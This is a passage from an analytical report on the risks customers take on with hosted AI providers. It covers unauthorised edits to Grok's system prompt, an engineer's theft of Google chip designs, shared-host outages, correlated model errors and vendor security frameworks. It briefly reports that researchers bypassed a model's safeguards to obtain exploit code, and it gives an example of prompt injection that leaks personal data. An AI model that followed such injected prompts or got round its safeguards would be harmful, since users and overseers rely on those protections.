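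The change in May was much easier to notice. For a few hours on 14 May, Grok answered unrelated questions with false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one case in which a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics. *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* describes another user who asked how often the broadcaster HBO had changed its name and got a short answer followed by a rant.

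The next evening, xAI said that someone had modified the prompt of the bot that replies on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke company policy. This time, whoever made the edit had bypassed the review process entirely, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

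Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* notes that xAI did not say who made the unauthorized change. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company also did not disclose how it was made. An employee is the most likely culprit, since xAI responded with new restrictions on employees. But xAI's statement is also consistent with an outsider using a stolen staff login, as in the first Fireworks intrusion.

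### What xAI did afterwards

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so that anyone could comment on each change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

xAI kept its first promise by making the prompt public, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) confirms. Outsiders cannot tell how well it kept the other two, because it never described the extra checks. Readers also have to trust that Grok is running the published prompt, since someone who can bypass the review could change the live prompt without updating the public copy.

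In July 2025, after another change to its instructions, Grok produced the posts described in the headline of NPR's story, and xAI removed the directive that seemed to have encouraged them. There is no reported evidence that an employee added this directive without permission. A review can stop one person from acting alone, but it won't block a bad instruction that the company approves.

Customers may not be able to tell an approved change from an unapproved one. In April 2025, two months after xAI had disowned the February edit, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X. Grok gave the same cautious answer however the question was phrased, which The Decoder took as a sign of deliberate modification. xAI may have had good reasons for the new answer, but users saw roughly the same result as in February, and only xAI knew whether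 anyone had approved the change.

### Why one edit can reach everyone

Anyone who can edit the instructions that a provider adds to every prompt can change the answers all customers get, without needing any customer's API key. xAI's statement in May named only the bot on X, so business customers who built products on its models may not have noticed anything. The same kind of edit could still affect them wherever the provider also adds instructions to their requests.

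Users caught both Grok changes quickly because they could read one in the prompt and the other made Grok answer baseball questions with posts about South Africa. A more careful insider could do more damage. Suppose somebody at a provider added an instruction to leave earlier illnesses out of medical summaries. The insurer's claims staff would receive plausible summaries and would have to check the original reports to see what was missing.

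The Google theft harmed the company itself, which lost secrets that gave it an advantage over its competitors, and arguably the United States, which wants to keep its lead in AI. Unlike the Grok changes, the theft didn't alter any answers, and nobody has reported that it exposed customers' data.

### How an engineer copied Google's secrets

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. The Wire China reports from his trial that he copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google Drive.

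He uploaded the first 129 files on 21 May 2022. That month he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Chinese startup, which in June offered him a job as chief technology officer. The uploads continued until the spring of 2023. Prosecutors' estimate of the total grew from more than 500 files in the first indictment to more than 1,000 in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. By the trial, it was over 14,000 pages, of which 2,425 allegedly contained trade secrets.

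According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, these secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. They would help someone build a machine for training large models, but they did not include the models themselves.

TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* lists several defences Google had in place: logs of file transfers, limits on who could open sensitive documents, and data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material leaving the network. But a member of Google's security team testified that copying the text into Notes removed the details the software relied on, such as a document's author and its internal folder. Google's logs did record activity on Ding's laptop, along with about 3 trillion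 other data points a day.

In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, some with information about its employees, and suspected that he might be leaving and recruiting colleagues. An investigator called him on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case.

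Ding took the call in China. Two weeks earlier, he had presented his startup to investors in Beijing, with a slide claiming that "we" had developed Google's computing platform. His intern in California was swiping Ding's badge to make it look as if Ding was in the office. His laptop's IP address showed that he was in China, but Google did not compare it with the badge records.

He resigned on 26 December. The Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he signed the statement. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reports that Google learned of the Beijing presentation three days after he resigned. The news came from outside the company, and nobody has said publicly who sent it. Google then cut off his access, searched the logs and found the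 uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

### What the courts decided

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August for lack of such proof and upheld the trade secret convictions.

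On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution to Google. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives it as $2,500. Ding is appealing.

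The judge's descriptions of the theft seem to conflict. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the August ruling. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" at the sentencing. Perhaps he meant that Ding stole persistently but had no clear plan for using what he took.

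Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anyone or even opened them after the upload. The experts disagreed about how much harm the documents could do. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. The government's experts said the documents would let Ding skip large parts of the design work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Both may be right, since even incomplete plans can save an engineer years of work.

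The US government evidently still sees a national interest in the case. Ding had listed state-owned Chinese companies as prospective customers and had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. In October 2026, two months after the judge rejected the espionage convictions, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* attributes the decision to the State Department, which did not have to meet a criminal court's standard of proof.

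### What AI companies promise about insiders

When AI companies write about insiders in their safety policies, they mostly have the theft of model weights in mind. The usual yardstick comes from the American research organisation RAND, which in 2024 defined five security levels by the attackers that each should probably stop:

| RAND security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
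| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whoever is vulnerable |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking services |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used these levels in the 2025 versions of its safety framework. It recommended level 2, which is below the level RAND designed to stop insiders, for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommended levels 3 and 4 only for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research.

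Anthropic wrote its own standard, and in May 2025, shortly before first applying its stricter tier of protection, it narrowed the range of insiders that this tier had to stop. The revised text left out insiders working for a state, as well as employees who already had access to the systems that process model weights or could request it. Those employees are the best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic also announced that access to the weights would require two people's authorisation, but it no longer claimed that its safeguards would stop these employees. It has since replaced that version of the policy.

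OpenAI said in a 2024 post about the security of its research systems that staff needed approval from more than one person to access storage containing model weights, and that this access expired after a set time.

These are sensible measures for protecting weights, but neither case involved weights. Someone at xAI changed a few lines of text, and Ding copied design documents. A provider could reach RAND's level 3 for its weights and still let one engineer rewrite the instructions that every customer's model receives. Customers reading these policies should therefore ask separately who can change the prompts, filters and choice of model, and whether anyone can do so alone.

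### Two-person approval and other controls

Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only after a second authorised person agrees to it. The software that installs the change has to enforce this, because an employee in a hurry can ignore a rule that exists only in a policy document. Strict enforcement would probably have stopped the May edit to Grok, which bypassed the review, unless the person behind it could also switch off the enforcement or had an accomplice.

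The February edit is a less certain case because there was a review, and the reviewers missed the edit. Reviewers tend to skim when an update contains dozens of changes. xAI could have reduced that risk by sending each system prompt change to a reviewer separately, with the altered lines marked.

The main drawback of two-person approval is delay. If a prompt is producing dangerous answers at 3 a.m., the engineer on duty has to wake a colleague or use an emergency override, and every override needs an alert and a later check so that overrides don't become routine. The delay seems acceptable for prompts, because they are short and a company can plan most changes to them. Two-person approval would have worked less well against the theft at Google. Engineers read internal documents all day, and a colleague could not approve every page. Google could have required approval for large transfers to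 personal accounts, but it would first have had to recognise Ding's PDF files as confidential.

Least access means that employees can open or change only what their work requires. At xAI, this would limit how many people can change the prompt, though the employee who changed it in February may well have needed that permission. The two sides in the Google trial described the company's existing limits very differently. According to the indictment, only a subset of employees had access to the secrets. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents in question, and that some carried no confidentiality notice.

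The lawyers had a motive to make Google's rules look lax, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. If they were right about the number, tighter limits would have made the theft smaller. Ding could still have stolen some of the documents, because he worked on these chips and needed them for his job. Tight limits also slow down honest engineers, who often solve a problem by reading another team's notes.

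A log helps only if the insider can't rewrite it undetected. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, so a deletion or alteration breaks the chain. The company also has to keep a copy out of the insider's reach, because the insider could otherwise recalculate the whole chain. Such a log would not have stopped the change to the prompt, but xAI could have used it to identify who made the change, as long as employees didn't share accounts.

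Google's logs were excellent evidence once someone looked at them. They recorded Ding deleting thousands of PDF files from his laptop and emptying the trash on the morning after Google suspended his access. But for 19 months nobody had a reason to look, and collecting more data would not have given them one. Automatically comparing badge swipes with laptop locations might have. It would also have raised some false alarms, because according to the intern's testimony, employees often swiped badges for colleagues after Google tightened its office attendance rules.

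Vetting before hiring would probably have caught neither employee. Google hired Ding three years before his first upload and more than a year before he began talking to a recruiter in China. xAI's employee apparently meant well. Repeated checks on outside business interests would have had a better chance of catching Ding, who had founded a company and was advertising it in public.

Such checks intrude on employees' private lives, and they can easily turn into suspicion of a whole nationality. The Wire China cites the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that brought mostly failed cases against academics of Chinese origin before the government ended it in 2022. It would be fairer to require all employees to declare outside jobs and to apply the same spot checks to everyone. This would also cover employees who plan to take secrets to an American competitor.

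### How common insider cases are

Critics of heavy spending on insider threats can point out that few cases are publicly known. In an earlier case at Google, Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in its self-driving car unit, took trade secrets when he left and received an 18-month sentence in 2020. According to the US Department of Justice, the judge called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. Even with Ding and the Grok changes, the list is short compared with the fourteen AI platforms that reported intrusions within a few weeks in late 2026. On those numbers, a provider with a limited budget should deal with outside attackers first.

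But customers see only the cases that become public, and these two did so largely by chance. Google had already questioned Ding, accepted his signed statement and closed its inquiry into 66 files. Without the outside tip, he would probably have flown to Beijing, and that inquiry would have been the only trace. The Grok edits came to light because users could see their effects. A company that discovers a less visible edit can reverse it in minutes and may see no reason to tell anyone.

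Insiders are also harder to recognise than intruders because their actions look like ordinary work. Even a long investigation may not establish whether an insider was responsible. Microsoft thought it unlikely that an insider had taken its signing key, but it had no log showing who did.

None of this shows how many cases stay hidden, and outside break-ins go unreported too. The short list of known cases doesn't suggest that insider incidents are common, and is only weak evidence that they are rare. For a customer, the possible damage is a better guide to the risk than the number of known cases. The potential damage is greatest where one employee can change the answers everyone gets, and requiring a second person to approve those changes would take the provider little effort.

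## When many customers rely on the same few hosts

The unauthorised edits at xAI reached everyone who used Grok. Even without an attacker or disloyal employee, a software fault or a government order can cut off just as many customers in one afternoon.

### Few model developers, fewer clouds

A customer of hosted AI depends on a developer for the model and on a cloud company for the machines, and cloud companies seem to be the more concentrated of the two. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms about AI, and 118 replied. The top three cloud suppliers made up 73% of all the cloud suppliers the firms named, and the top three model suppliers made up 44% of the model suppliers named. In 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure for all uses, including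 AI.

These figures are only a rough guide. The survey counted names rather than money or traffic, the competition authority did not separate AI from other computing, and both predate the models on sale at the end of 2026. But by November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, had listed dependence on a few suppliers among the main ways AI could threaten the financial system.

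Competing models also run on the same companies' machines. AWS, Google and Microsoft all host Claude, and customers can reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure or Amazon's Bedrock. Anthropic pays SpaceX, which owns Grok, $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres, according to a TechCrunch story relayed in Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. A company that uses Claude and keeps Grok in reserve may therefore depend on SpaceX's data centres for both.

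### The AWS failure of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, a fault in one AWS database, DynamoDB, disrupted services around the world. DynamoDB stores data for customers and for many of AWS's other services. The fault affected it only in Northern Virginia, but that is AWS's most popular region.

Software finds DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS updates these entries automatically and runs several copies of the updating program in case one fails. That night, two of the copies interfered with each other. One fell behind and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. The other was clearing out old data and deleted that set, which left the directory entry empty. The database was still running, but software could no longer find it, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand. InfoQ (2025) describes the cause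 as a latent defect, meaning one that had gone unnoticed in the system.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* says the disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day. DynamoDB itself recovered in less than three hours, but by then services that relied on it had developed their own problems. Customers had trouble starting new virtual machines, and from 5:30 a.m. some load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, failed to make connections.

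Amazon's early updates were too optimistic. At 2:27 a.m. Pacific time, Amazon said that most requests should be succeeding again, according to Sakshi Post's *AWS outage brings half the internet down*. The disruption lasted almost twelve more hours, so a customer who cancelled a switch to a backup because of that message would have regretted it.

Perplexity, an AI search engine, went down, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, publicly blamed AWS. Sakshi Post also lists ChatGPT among the disrupted services but quotes nobody from OpenAI. OpenAI signed its first large computing contract with AWS two weeks later, so any fault in ChatGPT probably lay in a smaller component around the model. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging app Signal was out for hours.

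AWS later explained the failure in detail. It has committed to publishing a summary after every major failure and keeping each one online for at least five years. These summaries help customers judge whether their own backups share the same weakness.

### Four chatbots fail on one evening

Customers know much less about the disruption of 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had problems at about the same time. El Balad's *على رأسها ChatGPT وجروك .. عطل مفاجئ يضرب منصات الذكاء الاصطناعي الشهيرة* lists about 6,300 complaints for Claude, 2,800 for ChatGPT and 1,800 for Grok on Downdetector, a website where users report outages. The code editor Cursor failed too. It depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for its models, according to Tothemaonline's *Αποκαταστάθηκαν σε μεγάλο βαθμό τα προβλήματα σε ChatGPT, Claude, Grok και Gemini*.

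Nobody has established a common cause for the outages, though their timing made people suspect one, such as a large cloud provider or the routing of internet traffic. Rediff's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude face outages; AWS also hit* quotes the companies' status messages. OpenAI acknowledged errors in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Anthropic said it had found the cause of errors in three named models and was working on a fix. A fault in internet routing would probably have affected all of Anthropic's models, so the fact that it named only three is slight evidence of a problem inside the company.

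Outages can also spread without shared equipment. When ChatGPT stops, many of its users open Claude or Gemini, and the extra traffic may overload those services. Complaint counts are poor evidence for which explanation is right, because users whose own connection has failed may blame whichever website they were trying to open. Users that evening also complained about Spectrum, an American internet provider.

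Whichever explanation is right, a company that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT might have found both unreliable on the evening it needed the backup.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 even though the machines running it were working. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern.

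Anthropic decided to exclude all users from the model, although the government's order excluded only foreigners. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. American customers therefore lost a model that the order allowed them to use.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which also sells access to Claude. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic says that much weaker models could do the same. The company had reason to play down the finding, but it names the models, so others can test its claim. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials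 had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on its own services the next day. Customers who used Fable 5 through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft waited longer, with Anthropic promising only to restore their access "as quickly as possible". A second host for the same model would not have helped during the suspension, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran.

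Customers' obvious option was to switch to an older model, since Anthropic's other models stayed available. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so probably few customers had built much on it. An equally sudden order against a model that a company had used for a year would do far more harm.

The model also came back with a stricter filter, which Anthropic added to block the technique that Amazon had found. The filter passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8 and, as Anthropic admits, stops more harmless coding requests than before. BridgeMind, a group that tests coding models, said its debugging score for Fable 5 had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because so many tasks now went to Opus. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody has independently verified these results. Customers should still have repeated their own tests before relying on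 the model again.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans. They would also require companies to collect proof of nationality from every chatbot user, creating another store of personal data that could be stolen.

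### OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor

Cursor had more warning. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX bought the company, OpenAI announced plans to stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

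OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, but refused to supply any future models in the meantime, so Cursor's users would fall behind before the cutoff date.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. That low share was Cursor's best protection against losing access to those models. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic promised to keep adding computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

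Developers who preferred OpenAI's models could have connected Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts with an API key, or gone through Azure or Bedrock. This would have been an incomplete replacement because several of Cursor's most convenient features need access that runs through Cursor itself (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*).

The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without naming a new end date, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that included OpenAI's latest models. By then, SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the deal strengthens protections around the use of the models and their outputs. OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams, but Clubic notes that OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind.

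So Cursor's customers lost little, apart from three months of uncertainty and any time they spent preparing to move. But neither they nor Cursor could have prevented the cutoff, which came from a dispute that two larger companies settled between themselves.

### Routine retirement

Providers withdraw models far more often for ordinary reasons. OpenAI generally retires models that are two generations old to free machines for newer ones, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026). In June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5 and o3 would leave its API on 11 December. After that date, requests for them return an error. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) adds that versions that customers fine-tuned on their own data stop working the same day.

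From 1 December 2026, Google instead sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) warns that the answers, speed and cost will change. Returning an error is more disruptive but easier to notice. An insurer that has carefully tested one model on medical reports may prefer an error to summaries from a model it has never tested.

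Six months' notice is enough for most customers to adapt, if they read it. But the replacement may cost more. OpenAI's suggested successor to GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input, which would immediately raise bills for developers who send many simple requests.

### What sharing a host changes

Suppose 1,000 customers each face a 1% chance per year that their host fails. The average number of customers hit per year is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, whether each has its own host or they all share one. Sharing a host changes the standard deviation, which measures how far the number in a given year is likely to be from that average.

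If 1,000 customers each have a separate host, and the hosts fail independently with a 1% chance each year, the standard deviation of the number of customers affected in a year is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. In most years, between 7 and 13 customers are affected, and more than 20 are affected in fewer than two years out of a thousand. If all the customers share one host with the same chance of failure, either nobody is affected or all 1,000 are, and the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.5.

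A large host may be safer than a small one, so the table also includes a shared host with a yearly risk of 0.2%:

| Arrangement | Average hit per year | Standard deviation | Chance that nobody is hit in a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 separate hosts, 1% risk each | 10 | 3.1 | 0.004% |
| 10 hosts with 100 customers each, 1% risk each | 10 | 31.5 | 90.4% |
| 1 shared host, 1% risk | 10 | 99.5 | 99% |
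| 1 shared host, 0.2% risk | 2 | 44.7 | 99.8% |

The safer host is better on average because it fails a fifth as often, but each failure still affects all its customers. Making a host five times safer reduces the standard deviation by only a little more than half, because the standard deviation is roughly proportional to the square root of the risk. To match the standard deviation of 1,000 separate hosts, the shared host would need a yearly risk of about one in 100,000.

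An individual customer has little reason to care whether others use the same host. Its own risk is 1% either way, and if the shared host's risk were only 0.2%, choosing it would be rational. The extra danger falls on people outside the contract. When one hospital's AI system fails, the hospital can send patients elsewhere, but that doesn't work if every hospital in the region uses the same host. This is one reason financial regulators want to supervise critical suppliers directly.

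The calculation also assumes that the risk does not depend on the number of customers. This is reasonable for a software fault but doubtful for theft, since a host with 1,000 customers offers a much larger reward for a single break-in and will attract more capable attackers.

### What a second provider adds

A customer can try to protect itself by using two hosts. If each has a 1% chance of failing in a year and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

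Hosts often share a cloud, a gateway or a software package. Reliability engineers allow for this by assuming that a fraction of each host's failures has a common cause that disables both hosts. If each host fails with a probability of 0.01 and that fraction is 10%, the common cause occurs with a probability of 0.001, and each host fails on its own with a probability of 0.009. The combined probability that both fail is then about 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108. This is almost eleven times the estimate of 0.0001 for independent hosts, and common causes account for more than 90% of the combined probability.

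Even this understates their importance for short outages. Two unrelated half-day outages in the same year have only about a one in 365 chance of overlapping, while outages with a common cause usually overlap.

A third host hardly helps if the common cause disables it too, since the chance that all three fail is still about 0.001. Halving the share of failures that have a common cause to 5% helps much more, lowering the chance that two hosts both fail to about 0.0006. A customer would therefore do better to find out what its two hosts have in common than to sign up with a third.

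The right backup also depends on the cause of the failure:

| Event | Same model at a second host | Another developer's model | Downloaded open model on the customer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS failure, October 2025 | Works if the second host does not depend on the same AWS region | Works on the same condition | Works |
| Suspension of Fable 5, June 2026 | Fails | Works | Works |
| Planned Cursor cutoff, November 2026 | Would have worked in part, through Azure or Bedrock | Would have worked | Would have worked where the editor supports it |
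| Retirement of an old model | Works only if the second host keeps the model longer | Works after new tests | Works |

The option in the last column looks best, but the customer must buy or rent suitable machines and maintain them, and the open model may be less capable. Reliability also depends on the customer's own engineers, so a small company could easily have more outages this way than with AWS.

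Adding a second host makes a leak more likely. If each host has a 1% chance of leaking the customer's data in a year and both hold all of it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% when the leaks are independent. It is about 1.89% if 10% of each host's leaks come from a cause that affects both hosts.

If the two risks are equal, adding a second host lowers the chance of losing all service from 1% to 0.11% and raises the chance of a leak from 1% to 1.89%, a change of 0.89 percentage points in each case. Ignoring its price, the second host is then worth having only if losing all service does more harm than a leak. In practice, outages are probably more common than leaks, which favours the second host, but a leak of medical reports does lasting damage, while most outages end within a day.

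A customer can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the second host on standby. The customer opens an account there, tests the model with invented data, and sends real requests only when the first host fails. The second host then receives a few hours of text instead of a year's. The main danger is that nobody repeats the tests and the standby fails when it is needed, perhaps because its model has been retired.

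### Different models, same mistakes

A second model can also check the first. The insurer might have one model summarise a medical report and another look for errors in the summary, on the assumption that models from different developers make different mistakes.

That assumption is only partly true. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and on a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that guessed at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same design shared more errors. The larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same errors, even when their developers and designs differed.

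Suppose the insurer compares two models' answers and calls in a person whenever they disagree. If the models give the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the comparison misses those cases. It still catches most cases where only one model is wrong, so a second model is useful, though it offers less protection than you might expect from a different brand.

Likely reasons include training on much of the same public text and copying from each other's outputs, as xAI admitted doing with OpenAI's models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. If that trend continues, customers who replace both their models with the best available ones will gain accuracy but lose some of the benefit of having two.

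The 60% figure should be treated with caution. Some leaderboard questions have wrong answer keys, so two models that both answer such a question correctly will count as sharing an error. This would inflate the correlation most for the most accurate models. The study also used models older than those on sale in late 2026, and it tested them on multiple-choice questions. A summary of a medical report can go wrong in many more ways than an answer to a question with four options, so identical errors may be rarer in summaries.

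A shared error triggers no alarm, unlike an outage. If many insurers used similar models to assess claims, they could all reject the same unusual but valid claim, and switching insurers would not help the claimant.

### The case for a large host

The main argument against customers spreading themselves over many small hosts is that security has high fixed costs. If a good security team costs $10 million a year, a host with 10,000 customers pays $1,000 per customer. A host with 100 customers would have to pay $100,000 per customer, so it will probably hire a smaller team.

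The earlier cases partly support this. Long before the Microsoft breach, Google and AWS redesigned their systems to limit the damage from stolen keys, work that few small companies could have afforded. Many of the platforms that intruders broke into in the autumn of 2026 were much smaller. But Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, still accepted a seven-year-old signing key in 2023, so being able to afford good security doesn't mean a company will choose to pay for it.

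Small hosts also tend to rent their machines from larger companies, so their customers may still depend on a large cloud. If the cloud has a 0.2% chance of failing in a year and the small host adds a 1% chance of its own, the customer's total risk is about 1.2%, six times the risk of using the cloud alone. Fireworks' customers lost data through such a supplier.

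## What vendor AI security frameworks say about the vendor

A customer preparing for failures like these will probably start with the free security guides that AI vendors publish. These guides contain little about break-ins at the provider and almost nothing about the danger of thousands of customers relying on the same provider.

Google, Microsoft and AWS each publish an AI security guide, and so does the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group to which all three belong. Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023 as a public version of the rules it uses internally, and keeps it on a website without edition numbers. AWS News' *Securing generative AI* (2023) lists the first version of AWS's guide under 19 October 2023. AWS now calls the guide the AI Security Scoping Matrix and has added a companion for AI agents, the *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*.

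CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is the newest of the four. The group's governing board approved it on 26 May 2026, before the intrusions at Hugging Face and Fireworks. CoSAI dates Microsoft's guide to 30 September 2024, six months after the Cyber Safety Review Board blamed Microsoft for the loss of its signing key.

### How the guides divide the work

Cloud companies call the division of security duties between vendor and customer "shared responsibility". Microsoft divides AI into three layers for this purpose: the platform runs the model, the application connects it to users and data, and the usage layer covers what people do with it. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for securing it. A company that buys a finished product such as Microsoft's Copilot leaves most of the security work to Microsoft. An insurer that builds an application on a model rented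 through Foundry must also secure the application, and a company that runs a model on rented machines does most of the security work itself.

This division is sensible because Microsoft controls its own servers and the insurer supervises its own staff. A Microsoft training page, *Describe the shared responsibility model*, confirms that the provider typically secures the environment in which the model runs. But the insurer can't learn from this how well Microsoft secures it.

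Microsoft recommends that customers start with finished products, because these require the least responsibility and expertise from the customer. That is good advice for a small company that would otherwise build something badly, but it also means Microsoft holds more of the customer's data and makes more of the decisions. Exchange Online, the service in which Storm-0558 read customers' email, was such a product.

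CoSAI is more precise about who answers for what. It splits an AI system into five layers and many components, and wants exactly one accountable party for each. The aim is to end the quarrel in which the model provider blames the customer's settings, the cloud company points to the customer, and the application team blames the model. In CoSAI's example, a malicious prompt makes a chatbot reveal personal data:

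- the model provider answers for how easily the prompt fooled the model
- the cloud platform answers for keeping the damage away from its other tenants
- the application's developer answers for the missing filters
- the company that deployed the chatbot answers for which data it could reach

CoSAI makes the developer of a finished AI application accountable for its system prompt, so xAI would have been accountable for the unauthorised edits to Grok's system prompt, whoever made them.

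Responsibility for a stolen signing key is harder to assign. CoSAI has a single entry for identity and access management, in which the cloud platform does the work and the customer is accountable. That is reasonable for deciding which employees may log in, but read literally, it would also make the State Department accountable for a key that only Microsoft held. CoSAI surely doesn't intend that, because elsewhere it tells platforms to supply robust identity tools and keep intruders out of their infrastructure. Separate entries for the customer's permissions and the provider's keys would remove the ambiguity.

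CoSAI's summary table breaks the one-party rule more clearly. For a customer that rents bare machines, it labels all five layers both "customer-owned", meaning the customer has full accountability, and "provider-managed", meaning the provider owns and operates them. Longer tables in the appendix resolve most of the contradiction, but a manager who reads only the summary could conclude that either party is in charge.

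### Which failures the guides name

Google's *Risks* comes closest to naming a compromise of the provider. Three of its 15 entries describe parts of such a compromise. "Model Source Tampering" covers changes to a model's code or weights, "Model Exfiltration" covers the theft of a model, and "Model Deployment Tampering" covers attacks on the software and machines that serve it. As an example of deployment tampering, Google cites researchers who found that models on Hugging Face shared inference infrastructure, so a malicious model could tamper with any other.

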